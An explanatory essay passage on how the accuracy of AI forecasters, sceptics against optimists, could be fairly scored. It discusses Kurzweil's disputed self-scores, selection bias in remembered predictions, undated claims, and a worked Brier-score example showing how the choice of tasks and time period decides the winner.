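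Scorers can disagree widely about how accurate a forecaster was. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil, an optimist, published a long list of predictions for 2009, and he later gave himself a score of 86 per cent. Volunteers who marked his predictions for the 2014 study found about 42 per cent true or partly true. Luu marked the predictions behind the 86 per cent figure and gave them 7 per cent.

### Why famous failures cannot settle the matter

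Most discussions of whether sceptics or optimists forecast better rely on anecdotes, which each side picks to support its own view. People retell a prediction that machines will never do something if a machine later does it. They rarely collect correct sceptical predictions, such as one made in 1990 that machines would not translate novels well by 1995, because no event draws attention to them.

Claims without dates make forecasters' records even harder to judge. Since a later machine might still do X, nobody can confirm "machines will never do X" or refute "machines will one day do X". Both claims are settled only if a machine does X, so anyone who counts only the settled claims will find every sceptic wrong and every optimist right, however good their judgement was.

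The optimists lose this advantage when their dates are counted. Simon's forecasts look bad because he gave dates, while people who only said that computers would one day play superb chess now look wise. Luu quotes Zitron as writing that it wasn't very useful to attach times to his claims, though he stood by his prediction. Luu also notes that Zitron made fewer dated claims afterwards. This made his record harder to score, but not better.

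### What a fair count would need

The scorer would have to fix the list of tasks in advance, preferably by drawing them at random from a much longer list. Forecasters would then give each task a probability of success by a certain date. A common measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better.

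Suppose a sceptic gives each of 20 tasks a 5 per cent chance and an optimist gives each a 25 per cent chance:

| | One task achieved | Five tasks achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.048 | 0.228 |
| Optimist | 0.088 | 0.188 |

The sceptic wins if machines achieve one task, and the optimist wins if they achieve five. Whoever picks the tasks can therefore largely decide the winner, for example by including many benchmarks that developers are working on or many household jobs for robots.

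A count of correct forecasts depends as much on the period chosen as on the tasks. A count from 1965 to 1985 would have favoured Dreyfus, while one from 2022 to 2026 favours people who expected rapid progress. Many tasks within each period depend on the same few advances, so adding questions about the same years helps less than adding questions about other decades.

Testing whether reasoning from present limits is a good method would also require knowing how the forecasters reasoned. They could write down their reasons beforehand, so that a scorer could compare the accuracy of those who cited current failures with that of those who cited a trend. A simpler test, without forecasters, would be to apply the Forecasting Research Institute's two rules, no change and continued trend, to the AI questions alone and see which comes closer at one, five and twenty years.

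More questions from the 2022 tournament will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists (roughly, a machine that matches people at most kinds of thinking). Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent. These forecasts can be checked, though the answer depends on one philosopher's opinion.
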